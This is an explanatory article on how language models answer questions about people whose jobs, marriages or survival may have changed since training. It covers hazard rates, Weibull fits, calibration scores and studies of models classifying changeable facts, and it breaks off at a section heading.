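# How language models handle facts about people that go out of date at different rates

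## What makes a fact about a person go out of date?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. That text ends at some date, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. They often ask it about other people, such as who runs a company, where an author lives or whether an actor is still alive. The model answers from the older text, and some kinds of facts in it go out of date faster than others. A person's birthplace doesn't change, but the job title given on a ten-year-old web page may well be wrong.

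Many current systems can search the web before they answer, but this helps only if they do so. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested search-equipped models on recent deaths and departures from office. The models nearly always found a death when asked about it directly, but often missed it when a request only depended on it. It therefore matters which facts about a person can go out of date, and how.

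### Kinds of attribute

Here is an invented encyclopedia entry from March 2025:

> Nora Tveit (born 12 May 1968 in Tromsø) is a Norwegian geologist. She holds a doctorate from the University of Bergen and heads the survey department at Kvartsfjell, a mining company. Tveit, 56, lives in Trondheim with her husband, Paul Osei, and is a leading expert on quick clay.

An *attribute* is a kind of fact about a person, such as birthplace or employer. The attributes in Tveit's entry can go out of date in different ways.

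| Kind of attribute | In the entry | How the claim stops being true |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | birthplace, date of birth | It doesn't |
| One-way | being alive, holding a doctorate | At most one change, with no way back |
| Replaceable | employer, post, spouse, city | Another value takes over, or none does; the old value can return |
| Computable | age | On a known day, every year |
| Gradual or comparative | "leading expert" | By degrees, or because other people change |

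A stated age is certain to be wrong within twelve months, but it is also the easiest fact in the entry to correct. A model can calculate Tveit's age from her birth date and today's date, and the only news it needs about her is that she is still alive. In December 2026, a model that copies "56" from the entry is two years out, since the calculation gives 58.

Universities revoke degrees so rarely that an old sentence saying Tveit has a doctorate can still be trusted. A sentence saying she has no doctorate can go out of date, because she may earn one later. A list of her prizes that stops in 2025 can also go out of date, since it will leave out any later ones, though the prizes it does include are still correct.

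"Leading expert" has no last day. It can also lapse while Tveit does nothing at all, if younger colleagues overtake her.

Researchers mostly use a coarser split. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) sorted the 44 relations in an older test set by hand. It kept 28 as unaffected by time and dropped "works for" and "is a member of" because their answers may change. In *MuLan* (2024), Fierro, Garneau and colleagues sorted 35 relations from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, into three groups. Twelve are immutable with a single value (place of birth, native language), ten are immutable with several values (award received, educated at), and thirteen are mutable, including employer, position held, residence, unmarried partner and sports team.

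The group of immutable relations with several values serves as a control, because several values for one attribute don't by themselves show that anything has changed. Training text may put the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon at Paris Saint-Germain in one sentence and at Juventus in another because he changed clubs. It may also say in one sentence that Chile borders Peru and in another that it borders Bolivia, but Chile borders both at the same time.

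Some of the classifications in *MuLan* are debatable. It treats religion, citizenship and field of work as immutable, though people convert, naturalise and switch fields. It also treats place of death as immutable, which is right, except that the fact doesn't exist until the person dies.

A yes-or-no split also loses the difference between an attribute that changes every other year and one that changes once in a lifetime, if ever. *Volatility* keeps it: how quickly facts of a given kind tend to stop being true. The usual measure is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a fact which is still true stops being true. If 100 department heads are in post on 1 January and 15 of them have left by the end of December, the hazard rate is roughly 15% a year. (That figure is made up; measured rates differ a great deal between attributes.)

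### The asymmetry of death

The statement "Nora Tveit is dead" stays true once it is true, but "Nora Tveit is alive" can become false on any day. An obituary from 1995 therefore still establishes that she is dead, while a profile from last spring doesn't quite establish that she is alive. A model working from old text will describe some dead people as living. If it describes a living person as dead, the error comes from a bad source, a confusion between people with the same name, or invention, rather than from outdated information.

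A person's death also makes other facts about them out of date. On the day Tveit dies, she stops heading the department, living in Trondheim and being Osei's wife. Her birthplace and doctorate stay the same, but English still changes the tense, because "Tveit is from Tromsø" implies that she is alive and "was from" suggests that she is not. A change of job affects fewer facts, though it may also involve a move to a new city.

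This puts a ceiling on every claim about what a person is doing now. Tveit can only head the department if she is alive, so

P(still in post) = P(alive) × P(still in post, given that she is alive),

and the result can never exceed P(alive). For a woman of 58 over two years, the ceiling hardly matters. For a professor of 95 who has lived in the same house for decades, nearly all the doubt about the address may be doubt about whether the professor is alive.

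Phukan and colleagues had to account for this asymmetry in their test, which needed requests that a recent event invalidates without any obvious sign. For a death, the request has to call for the person's future participation. One example asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword, and Tony Hoare was an obvious choice until he died on 5 March 2026. For a departure from office, the request has to depend on the authority of the post, as when someone is needed to sign a pledge on behalf of a European capital. Anne Hidalgo could no longer do that for Paris after she left the mayor's office on 28 March 2026, though she could still write a foreword.

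### Dated claims, changed facts and wrong records

A claim about a person doesn't go out of date if it states the time it applies to. If "Tveit headed the survey department in March 2025" is true, it stays true even after "Tveit heads the survey department" has become false. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) called a sentence eternal if its truth value stays the same over time and from speaker to speaker. A writer can make an ordinary present-tense sentence eternal by replacing the implied "now" with a date and filling out the names until they pick out one person. A *dated answer* from a language model, such as "head of the survey department as of March 2025", also replaces the "now" with a date. It avoids going out of date partly by claiming less, so someone who wants to write to the current head of department still has to guess whether Tveit is the right addressee.

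Philosophers of language have long disputed whether what an undated sentence expresses can itself change from true to false. Brogaard (2017), in *Time and Tense*, discusses an argument by Mark Richard in which Mary once believed that Nixon was president and still believes everything she once believed. Richard thought it obvious that Mary need not believe that Nixon is president now, since what she believed was that Nixon was president *then*. Brogaard is unconvinced, because most people find little wrong with inferring that Mary still believes the same thing when the example uses Obama instead. The Nixon version may sound bad only because its conclusion makes Mary look foolish. Brogaard also doubts that human memory records a precise time for what it stores.

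A language model tends to lack information about when a fact was true. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) point out in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that training generally ignores the dates of documents. Their test set includes the incomplete sentence "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", where the right answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. Without a year, there is no single right answer, and the training text contains plenty of support for both clubs.

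Dates also distinguish a fact that changed from a record that was always wrong. Suppose a new web page places Tveit at the University of Oslo. If she moved there in 2026, the old entry is still right about 2025. If she had been in Oslo all along and the entry confused her with a namesake, it was wrong even about 2025. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, a chapter in Peter Gärdenfors's volume *Belief Revision*, call the first case an update, which brings a body of knowledge into line with a world that has changed. They call the second a revision, which takes in new information about a world that has not changed.

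Learning that something was already true and learning that it has become true call for different inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives an example in which you know that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells you that it holds a book, you can conclude that there is no magazine, but if they tell you that they have *since* put a book on the table, you can't, because the magazine may have been there the whole time. Attaching a time to each sentence removes the confusion, because "book at time 1" rules out the magazine at time 1 and "book at time 2" does not.

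Wikidata's editors follow a similar rule, marking a statement as deprecated only if it contains an error or was never correct. Under Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, Hillary Clinton's past positions, including senator and secretary of state, keep a normal rank, and start and end times show when she held each one. Wikidata's guidance on deprecation says that a spouse likewise gets an end time after a divorce. The same guidance lists "person found to be alive" as a reason to deprecate a date of death, since the date was never correct. Wikidata's *end time (P582)* field is also called "left office" and "divorced". Falquet and Aljalbout (2026) give the example of George C. Scott and Colleen Dewhurst's marriage, which has start time 1960, end time 1965 and end cause divorce.

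### Terms for a model's answers

Suppose Tveit left Kvartsfjell for the University of Oslo in spring 2026, and in December 2026 someone asks a model where she works. The model learned about her from the March 2025 entry.

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. The *elapsed time* runs from the date of the evidence to the date of the question. If a model has a June 2025 cutoff, and a question in December 2026 depends on evidence from March 2025, the elapsed time is 21 months, although only 18 months have passed since the cutoff. The difference can be much larger, since a model's only evidence about a minor official may be a page written in 2014, even if its cutoff is in 2025. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, also distinguish the date of the training data, the date of any documents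 the system consults and the date of the question.

"Kvartsfjell" would be an *outdated answer*, one that used to be true. "The Geological Survey of Finland", where Tveit never worked, would be a *fabricated answer*. A test that checks only against the current employer marks both as wrong, although they have different causes and probably need different fixes.

The model has other options. *Hedging* means warning the reader that the answer may be out of date, as in "she works at Kvartsfjell, though this may have changed". *Abstention* means declining to answer, which Zhang and Choi proposed for facts that a system predicts to be out of date. *Retrieval* means looking up documents, such as the university's current staff list, before answering.

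*Calibration* is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. Calibration becomes harder as time passes, because confidence should fall faster for some facts than for others. Dhingra and colleagues compare the capital of Alaska, which is unlikely to change in twenty years, with its governor, whom hardly anyone could predict that far ahead. A model's wording may not show its confidence, so researchers sometimes use a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read a property from the model's internal activations, such as whether a fact is of a changeable kind.

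### Two scores

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Zhang and Choi compute it by ranking all of a system's answers by confidence and cutting the ranking into ten buckets of equal size. For each bucket they take the average confidence c and the share of correct answers a, and then average the differences:

ECE = (|c₁ − a₁| + |c₂ − a₂| + … + |c₁₀ − a₁₀|) / 10

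A perfect score is zero. A bucket with an average confidence of 0.9 but only 60% correct answers contributes a gap of 0.3.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For example, the positive cases could be correct answers and the score could be confidence. If three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer ranks higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The positive cases can also be outdated answers, with a probe's output as the score.

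If a model assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time, its ECE is near zero because its confidence matches its average accuracy. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because identical confidence scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence score doesn't change a model's AUROC but can make its ECE much worse.

Zhang and Choi measured how both scores change as answers go out of date. They graded T5, an older Google language model, on questions whose answers depend on the date (not all of them about people), first against the answers for 2018 and then against those for 2021. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.4%, ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.26, and AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.77. They then set the confidence to zero wherever the answer had changed, which requires knowledge that no deployed system has. T5's ECE dropped to 0.12, slightly better than in 2018,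 but its AUROC fell slightly further, to 0.75. For a second system, which retrieved passages from Wikipedia, the same adjustment improved both scores, lowering ECE from 0.43 to 0.17 and raising AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71.

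## How fast do different facts about people change?

Demographers, labour statisticians and consultancies measure how long people live, stay in jobs and hold high office. They publish the results in different forms, such as yearly percentages, medians, average lengths and counts of departures. Converting them all to hazard rates makes them comparable.

### From a yearly share to a half-life

Suppose that a fact has a constant hazard rate of h per year. If you cut each year into n short steps, the fact survives each step with probability 1 − h/n, and it survives t years with probability (1 − h/n)^(nt). As the steps get shorter, this approaches

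S(t) = exp(−ht),

where S(t) is the probability that the fact still holds after t years. The half-life, when S(t) reaches one half, is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69/h. The average time until the fact stops being true is longer, at 1/h, because a few facts last a very long time.

Published figures often give the share p of facts that stop being true within a year. Since 1 − p = exp(−h), the rate is h = −ln(1 − p). When p is small, h and p are nearly equal.

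According to Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies*, 411 of more than 3,600 companies worldwide changed chief executive in 2025, or 11%. That gives

h = −ln(1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.117 per year,

and a half-life of 0.693 / 0.117, or about 5.9 years. After three years S(3) is about 0.70. So a model that learned the names of 100 of these chief executives, and recited them perfectly three years later, would be wrong about 30 of them.

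If several events can each end a fact, their hazard rates add up. A marriage ends with a divorce or the death of either spouse, so its hazard rate is the sum of three rates. At current American death rates, death alone ends about 15% of marriages between two 85-year-olds within a year, if the spouses' deaths are independent.

### Yearly rates for some facts about people

Life tables are the best data of this kind. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the chance of dying within a year at every age up to 99. The table below uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026), a survey of American workers, for changes of employer. For changes of CEO at large American companies, it uses *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025), a release from the Conference Board, a business research group.

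*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on heads of government and sports coaches because these jobs change hands often. Britain changed prime minister five times in the 14 years from 2010 to 2023, and the football club Paris Saint-Germain changed head coach six times in the 12 years from 2012 to 2023. The two rows for such jobs each rest on a single office, so they are examples of a fast rate rather than averages.

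| Fact | Place and year | Ends within a year | Hazard rate per year | Half-life at a constant rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being alive, age 40 | US, 2024 | 0.22% | 0.0022 | 316 years | Arias and colleagues |
| Being alive, age 65 | US, 2024 | 1.3% | 0.013 | 54 years | Arias and colleagues |
| Being alive, age 85 | US, 2024 | 7.8% | 0.082 | 8.5 years | Arias and colleagues |
| Chief executive, S&P 500 | US, 2024 | 10% | 0.105 | 6.6 years | *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* |
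| Chief executive, large and mid-sized companies | Worldwide, 2025 | 11% | 0.117 | 5.9 years | Korn Ferry |
| Employer | US, January 2026 | about 21% | 0.23 | 3.0 years | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Prime minister | UK, 2010–2023 | 30% | 0.36 | 1.9 years | List of prime ministers |
| Head coach, Paris Saint-Germain | France, 2012–2023 | 39% | 0.50 | 1.4 years | List of coaches |

The half-life of 316 years is unrealistic because it assumes that a person stays 40. The yearly rates are still useful over short periods, and the highest is more than 200 times the lowest.

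Even a well-measured rate can shift from one year to the next. The Conference Board projected that CEO turnover in the S&P 500 would rise from 10% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, while turnover in the Russell 3000, a much broader set of American companies, stayed at 11%. Both figures count announcements, which may come before the departure itself. O'Kelley and Combe (2026), in *Global CEO Turnover Index*, counted 101 departures from the world's largest listed companies in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier and the lowest first half in nine years.

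How fast a fact changes also depends on how narrowly you state it. The employer row covers only leaving the organisation. The Oregon Employment Department's *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years* notes that the survey measures time with an employer, not time in the current role, so a manager's years may include some in a lower job. "Works at Kvartsfjell" should therefore stay true longer than "heads the survey department at Kvartsfjell". Similarly, a street address goes out of date faster than a city, and a city faster than a country.

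The table has no figures for moving house, divorce or changing one's name. The main difficulty with divorce is choosing the denominator. Many published rates count divorces per 1,000 inhabitants, including children and single people. In a hypothetical country with a million inhabitants, 200,000 married couples and 2,000 divorces a year, that rate would be two per 1,000, or 0.2%, but 1% of marriages would end in divorce each year. Name changes tend to come with a marriage or divorce, so a single yearly rate for all adults would be too low for newlyweds and too high for nearly everybody else.

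There is hardly any data to tabulate for expertise, which has no clear end date. Elbadry and colleagues could build their test because Wikidata records start and end dates for the posts they chose. Even their larger set of 18 relations, which covers politics, honours, sport, companies and media, has no category for expertise.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) may come closest to measuring how fast expertise changes. It followed 107 Wikipedia articles through their revisions and found that opening sentences, where a phrase like "leading expert" would usually appear, lasted a median of 43 days before a noticeably different version replaced them. But Wikipedia's editors reword opening sentences for many reasons, and expertise surely lasts far longer than 43 days, so any rate for it is currently a guess.

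### Time served so far

The employer row is based on a survey of how long people have been with their current employer, which doesn't track when they leave. In January 2026 the median was 4.1 years, and 20.6% of workers had been with their employer for a year or less.

The 4.1 years is how long people had been in jobs they still held, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how long a typical American job lasts. It leaves out the time they would go on to spend in those jobs, which makes jobs look too short. But the survey also overrepresents long jobs, because they are more likely to be in progress at the time of the survey, and this makes jobs look too long.

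Either distortion can be the larger one, so the survey's average can be lower or higher than the average length of a completed job. Suppose every job lasts exactly eight years and people start at random times. The survey will find an average of four years served. Suppose instead that nine new jobs in ten last one year and the tenth lasts 20 years. The average completed job lasts 2.9 years, but most people at work on any given day are in 20-year jobs, so the survey will find an average of about seven years served.

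In a steady workforce, the time people have spent so far in their current jobs has the probability density S(a)/μ, where S(a) is the share of jobs that last longer than a years and μ is the average length of a completed job. If the hazard rate is a constant h, then S(a) is exp(−ha) and μ is 1/h, so the density is h·exp(−ha), which is also the density for the lengths of completed jobs. The two distortions cancel exactly only when the hazard rate is constant.

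The survey figure is still useful for a language model, because a model that reads "Tveit works at Kvartsfjell" on an ordinary web page also sees a job partway through. How long the statement stays true depends on how much longer the job lasts. In a steady workforce, the time remaining has the same distribution as the time served so far, because a random moment is as likely to fall a given time after a job's start as the same time before its end. If 20.6% of workers arrived within the past year, about 20.6% will leave within the next one. The figure in the table is calculated this way.

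This argument works only if the workforce is roughly steady. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026) counts 5.3 million hires and 5.3 million departures in June 2026, so it was steady that month. The argument doesn't hold within age groups, though. Workers aged 25 to 34 had a median of 3.0 years with their employer, compared with 9.6 years for those aged 55 to 64, but part of that gap exists because a 28-year-old hasn't had time to work anywhere for ten years.

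It also fails if the model's evidence is an announcement that someone has just been hired. The job is then just starting, so the lengths of completed jobs are the right comparison.

Business Chief's *Why are CEO Departures Rising at Successful Companies?* (2025) reports a Boston Consulting Group finding that chief executives who left in the first half of 2025 had served 6.8 years on average, down from 7.7 a year before. In a steady population, the yearly number of departures per post is 1/μ, where μ is the mean completed tenure, so these averages correspond to 0.15 and 0.13. Both rates are somewhat above the 11% that Korn Ferry counted. The two firms may have looked at different companies, and the average for one half-year depends heavily on which long-serving executives happened to retire in it.

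### Where a constant rate fails

The tenure survey contains enough information to test whether American jobs have a constant hazard rate, and they don't. If they did, every figure in it would imply the same rate:

- 20.6% of workers had served a year or less, which implies −ln(1 − 0.206), or 0.23 per year.
- The median was 4.1 years, which implies ln 2 / 4.1, or 0.17 per year.
- Among workers aged 25 and over, 31.1% of men and 29.0% of women had served ten years or more, which implies about 0.12 per year.

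The last figure covers only older workers, but the fall is too large for that to explain all of it. Monthly hiring data suggest that the early rate is even higher. According to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026), American employers hired the equivalent of 3.3% of their workforce in an average month of 2025, or about 40% over the year. If all those people had stayed, far more than 20.6% of workers would have been new. Some of the gap exists because the survey covers only each person's main job, but many new hires must also leave within months.

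The rate at which jobs end can fall with length of service even if no individual job becomes more secure. Suppose half of all new jobs have a constant hazard rate of 1 per year and half have a constant rate of 0.05. The average rate at the start is 0.53. After three years, only 5% of the fast-ending jobs are left, compared with 86% of the slow-ending ones, so the average rate among the surviving jobs has dropped to 0.10. In practice, individual jobs probably do become more secure, and the mix of surviving jobs probably shifts too. If a model can distinguish a seasonal job from a professorship, the type of job already provides much of the information that length of service would.

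The death rate, by contrast, rises with age. An American's chance of dying within a year is about 36 times as high at 85 as at 40. At 2024 death rates, half of all 40-year-olds would live for almost another 44 years, rather than the 316 years implied by holding the rate constant at its age-40 level. The half-life is about 20 years rather than 54 for 65-year-olds, and about six rather than 8.5 for 85-year-olds.

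Assuming a constant death rate causes little error over short periods, even at very high ages. A 95-year-old has a 22.5% chance of dying within a year. Applying that rate twice gives a 60% chance of surviving two years, while the life table gives 58%. A 58-year-old woman has an almost 99% chance of surviving two years. These figures are averages for the whole American population, and the people models are asked about may well be healthier or richer than average.

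Elections and fixed terms fit a constant rate worst. Of the 13 inaugurations of American presidents from 1977 to 2025, nine brought in a new president. Averaged over four-year terms, that is 0.17 changes per year, or a 16% chance of a change in any given year. But no president has left office between inaugurations since Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974. The real chance is close to zero for most of the term, then jumps to about 70% on inauguration day, whose date is known in advance.

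### The Weibull distribution

To let the hazard rate rise or fall smoothly, statisticians often use the Weibull distribution, which adds one number to the exponential formula:

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ).

The scale τ is the time by which about 63% of facts have stopped being true. The hazard rate at time t is (κ/τ)·(t/τ)^(κ−1), so the shape κ controls how the rate changes over time. If κ is 1, the rate is constant at 1/τ and the formula reduces to the exponential. If κ is above 1, the rate rises with time, as it does for mortality. If κ is below 1, the rate falls, so a fact that has already lasted a long time is likely to last longer still, which some writers call the Lindy effect. The half-life is τ·(ln 2)^(1/κ).

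Two points are enough to find both numbers. For American jobs in progress, the tenure survey suggests that S(1) is 0.794 and S(4.1) is 0.5. Taking logarithms gives (1/τ)^κ = 0.231 and (4.1/τ)^κ = 0.693. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 4.1^κ = 3.00, so

κ = ln 3.00 / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.78,

and τ comes out at about 6.6 years. This curve predicts that 25% of current jobs will last at least ten more years. The survey's share for workers aged 25 and over is about 30%, and including younger workers would bring it down a bit, so the fit is decent. A constant rate of 0.23 would have predicted 10%.

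The same method works less well for human lifetimes. If you start the clock at age 40 and match the life table at 65 and 85, κ is about 3, which correctly indicates that the death rate rises with age. But on the fitted curve 24% of 40-year-olds reach 95, compared with about 10% in the life table. When a life table is available, it makes more sense to look the number up there.

Karhade fitted Weibull curves to changing facts in general and found shape parameters below 1 almost everywhere. In the Wikipedia data, they ranged from 0.17 to 0.70. In records from Synthea, a program that simulates patients, nine of ten groups of facts had shapes from 0.26 to 0.64. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, at 1.48, because courses of chemotherapy end on schedule.

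These numbers shouldn't be applied to jobs and marriages, because the Wikipedia data record edits to articles and the patients in Synthea are simulated. The fitted shapes are also imprecise. When Karhade ran the survival fit on four groups of artificial facts with known shapes, the estimates were too low for two groups and too high for the other two. One group, meant to resemble treatments and employment, had a true shape of 1.2, but the fit returned 0.90, which turned a rising hazard rate into a falling one. For a group meant to resemble periodic check-ups, it returned 1.03 instead of 0.80.

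The log-normal curve, whose hazard rate rises to a peak and then falls, matched most of the groups better than the Weibull did. That pattern seems plausible for many posts, since few organisations replace someone in the first week, but Karhade's data can't show whether it holds for people's careers.

### A rate from the history of one office

Averages for a whole class of facts ignore what is known about a particular post. Elbadry and colleagues estimate a separate rate for each one from its own past. They count how often the holder changed before a model's training cutoff and divide by the number of years on record. This gives a yearly rate ρ, and the score for a question is

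1 − exp[−ρ × (query date − cutoff)].

The formula is 1 − S(t), the probability that a fact has changed by time t, with a constant rate of change. It needs no access to the model and serves as a baseline for a method that does. The formula ranked changed facts above unchanged ones about 71% of the time.

The office of British prime minister makes a convenient example. Take a model with a cutoff of 1 January 2024 and a record that starts on 1 January 2010, with Gordon Brown in office. The later holders up to the cutoff were:

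- David Cameron, from May 2010
- Theresa May, from July 2016
- Boris Johnson, from July 2019
- Liz Truss, from September 2022
- Rishi Sunak, from October 2022

That is five changes in 14 years, so ρ = 5/14 ≈ 0.36 per year. The score is 1 − exp(−0.18), or 16%, for a question six months after the cutoff, 30% after one year, and 66% after three years. Keir Starmer replaced Sunak on 5 July 2024, so a model that still answered "Rishi Sunak" on 1 January 2025 would have given an outdated answer. The formula put the chance of that at 30%.

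The 30% estimate was probably too low. The law required a general election by 28 January 2025, and Sunak's party was far behind in the polls. Anyone who knew this at the cutoff would have given a much higher number. The formula uses only the count of past changes, so it treats 2024 like any other year.

The result also depends a lot on where the record starts. From 1990 there were eight changes in 34 years, which gives a one-year score of 21%, while from 2016 there were four in eight years, which gives 39%. Five changes are too few for a precise estimate of the rate. The usual 95% interval for a count of five is 1.6 to 11.7, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.83 per year, and the one-year score anywhere from 11% to 57%.

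The formula makes two further simplifications that matter for some facts. It measures time from the cutoff, even if the model's evidence is years older. It also gives the chance of at least one change, while Elbadry and colleagues label a fact as changed only if someone else is the holder at the later date. Donald Trump was president in 2020 and again in 2026, so comparing those two years would show no change, although the office changed hands twice in between.

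The formula does worst with posts that have no recorded change of holder. On 1 January 2021, a history of the German chancellorship going back to 2006 contained no changes, because Angela Merkel had been in office since November 2005. That makes ρ zero, so the score stays at 0% for every later date. Yet Merkel had announced in 2018 that she would not run again, and Olaf Scholz succeeded her in December 2021. About 8% of the questions in the test by Elbadry and colleagues concern posts with no earlier change, and the formula can't rank them.

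One fix is to use data from similar posts, much as Karhade's model starts new subjects with the average for their group. If comparable offices change hands about once every five years, you could add one imaginary change and five imaginary years to every record. Merkel's rate would become (0 + 1) / (15 + 5), or 0.05 per year, and the one-year score would be about 5%. That is still far too low for 2021, but it is above zero and would grow with each year that passed.

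## Can models tell which facts change, and how often?

A model can use the rates at which jobs and marriages end only if it can tell which rate applies to a question. At a minimum, it has to distinguish questions with lasting answers, such as where someone was born, from questions whose answers can change, such as who employs them. Estimating how long an answer will last is harder.

### Lasting or changeable?

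Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, tested whether models can tell if the answer to a question will change. They used EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages. About 3,300 came from real users of a chat assistant, and GPT-4.1 generated the rest. Linguists assigned or checked each question's label, which is either "evergreen", meaning that the answer lasts, or "mutable".

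Pletenev and colleagues then showed 12 language models ten labelled examples and had them classify 1,270 test questions. They also trained a small classifier on the remaining questions. The scores below are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the model's picks for that class that are right with the share of the class's questions that the model finds.

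| Classifier | Weighted F1, average of seven languages |
|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.838 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.791 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k) | 0.366 |

Guessing does so well because the test set is uneven. A baseline of 0.637 implies that about three quarters of the questions belong to one class. GPT-4.1's score of 0.807 is therefore a smaller improvement over guessing than it might seem. Larger models don't always score higher, since Qwen's 32B model beat its 72B model.

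Some of the gap probably comes from disagreement about what counts as changeable. The prompt described mutable answers as typically changing within several years or less, while the linguists' guidelines treated most facts as established once they had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. A marriage of fifteen years, for example, falls between the two. The small classifier also had 3,487 examples to learn the linguists' habits from, while the language models had ten.

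Questions about people are hard to label as mutable or evergreen. "How old is Mike Tyson?" is labeled mutable and "Who is Messi?" evergreen, although a natural answer to the second would name his current club. The trained classifier wrongly labeled "How many works has Stephen King written?" as evergreen. Pletenev and colleagues point out that every question about a dead person would be evergreen, so a classifier needs information on whether the person is alive. That information may itself be out of date.

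The same team found that, on average, about a tenth of the questions in six popular test sets have answers that can change. One asks where Karin Stoltenberg's husband works. The stored answer is the United Nations, but he had died by 2025, so the test would mark an up-to-date model wrong.

*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) used a language model to flag time-sensitive questions, telling it to answer "yes" only if a question has a verifiable factual answer that can change over time. If an assistant sorted its users' questions this way, wrongly flagging a question would add an unnecessary search or caveat, while missing one could produce an outdated answer.

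### Does confidence fall on changeable facts?

A model might handle changeable facts sensibly without classifying them if its uncertainty were higher for those facts. Pletenev and colleagues tested for this link on 400 questions, half evergreen and half mutable. They used two standard measures of uncertainty, perplexity and mean token entropy, which are high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Across 11 models, the correlation between uncertainty and changeability ranged from 0.17 to 0.35. Even at 0.35, one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. A weak correlation makes sense because a model's uncertainty can be high for an obscure person's birthplace and very low for the current head of a famous company.

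Changeability is also a poor guide to whether a model is right. Pletenev and colleagues used their classifier's score to predict which answers from Llama 3.1 8B were correct on the six popular test sets. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. Combining the score with measures of uncertainty helped on most sets, but raised the best AUROC by at most 0.03. Few questions in these sets are changeable, so most of the model's mistakes must have had other causes.

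Earlier work on *MuLan* found a clearer difference in confidence. Fierro and colleagues tested six models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters, and defined confidence as the probability of the answer's first token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 2's confidence averaged 0.55 on fixed relations with one value, such as place of birth, and 0.28 on changeable ones.

The control group, fixed relations with several values, helps to explain this drop. If a person attended three universities, a model has to divide its probability among three correct answers, just as it may divide it among three successive employers. Llama 2's average confidence on this group was 0.41, so about half of the drop from 0.55 to 0.28 could come from having several plausible answers. The rest could be due to changeability, but it could also be due to obscurity, because the subjects of the changeable facts had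 Wikipedia pages in 65 languages on average, compared with 87 and 103 for the two fixed groups.

In the chat version of Llama 2, most of the difference in confidence disappeared. Its confidence was 0.88 on fixed single-valued relations, 0.83 on the control group and 0.79 on changeable relations. Chat training seems to have made the model almost equally confident about all three groups. Its score for correct answers also fell, from 56 to 32 out of 100.

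The averages hide large differences between attributes of people:

| Attribute | Group in *MuLan* | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | Fixed, one value | 87 | 79 |
| Citizenship | Fixed, several values | 80 | 80 |
| Position held | Changeable | 58 | 61 |
| Place of birth | Fixed, one value | 54 | 38 |
| Sports team | Changeable | 54 | 43 |
| Educated at | Fixed, several values | 53 | 48 |
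| Employer | Changeable | 43 | 43 |
| Place of death | Fixed, one value | 30 | 45 |
| Residence | Changeable | 24 | 36 |
| Unmarried partner | Changeable | 21 | 24 |

These scores measure how many words the model's answer shares with the closest answer in Wikidata, whether current or past. For example, Toni Nadal, Carlos Moyá and Francisco Roig are all acceptable answers for Rafael Nadal's coach. The low scores for residence and partner therefore can't be mainly due to outdated answers. The models often didn't name any place where the person had lived. Native language is easy because there are few likely answers, and scores for position held may be higher because many job titles share words.

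### Changeability in a model's activations

Fierro and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activations to separate changeable facts from fixed ones. The training data included fixed facts such as birthplaces and native languages, and changeable facts such as work locations and head coaches. They then tested the probes on relations that were not in this data, so memorising the training relations wouldn't help.

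The probes were right about 85% to 89% of the time when the fixed facts had one value, and 74% to 88% of the time when they had several. A simple classifier that saw only the wording of the question templates reached 64% and 60%, respectively. The activations therefore carry some information about whether a fact can change beyond what the wording gives, but this doesn't show that a model uses that information when it answers. The probes also don't detect whether a particular fact has changed since the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues train probes for that purpose.

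A third experiment put a new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", and then asked the models about it. Llama 2 answered with the new value 57% of the time for fixed single-valued facts, 65% for the control group and 73% for changeable facts. This makes sense, since people can change employers but not birthplaces. Four of the six models did best on changeable facts, but the original LLaMA showed the opposite pattern, at 72%, 65% and 59%. Some samples were small, with only 182 facts for Llama 2.

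### When models choose to search

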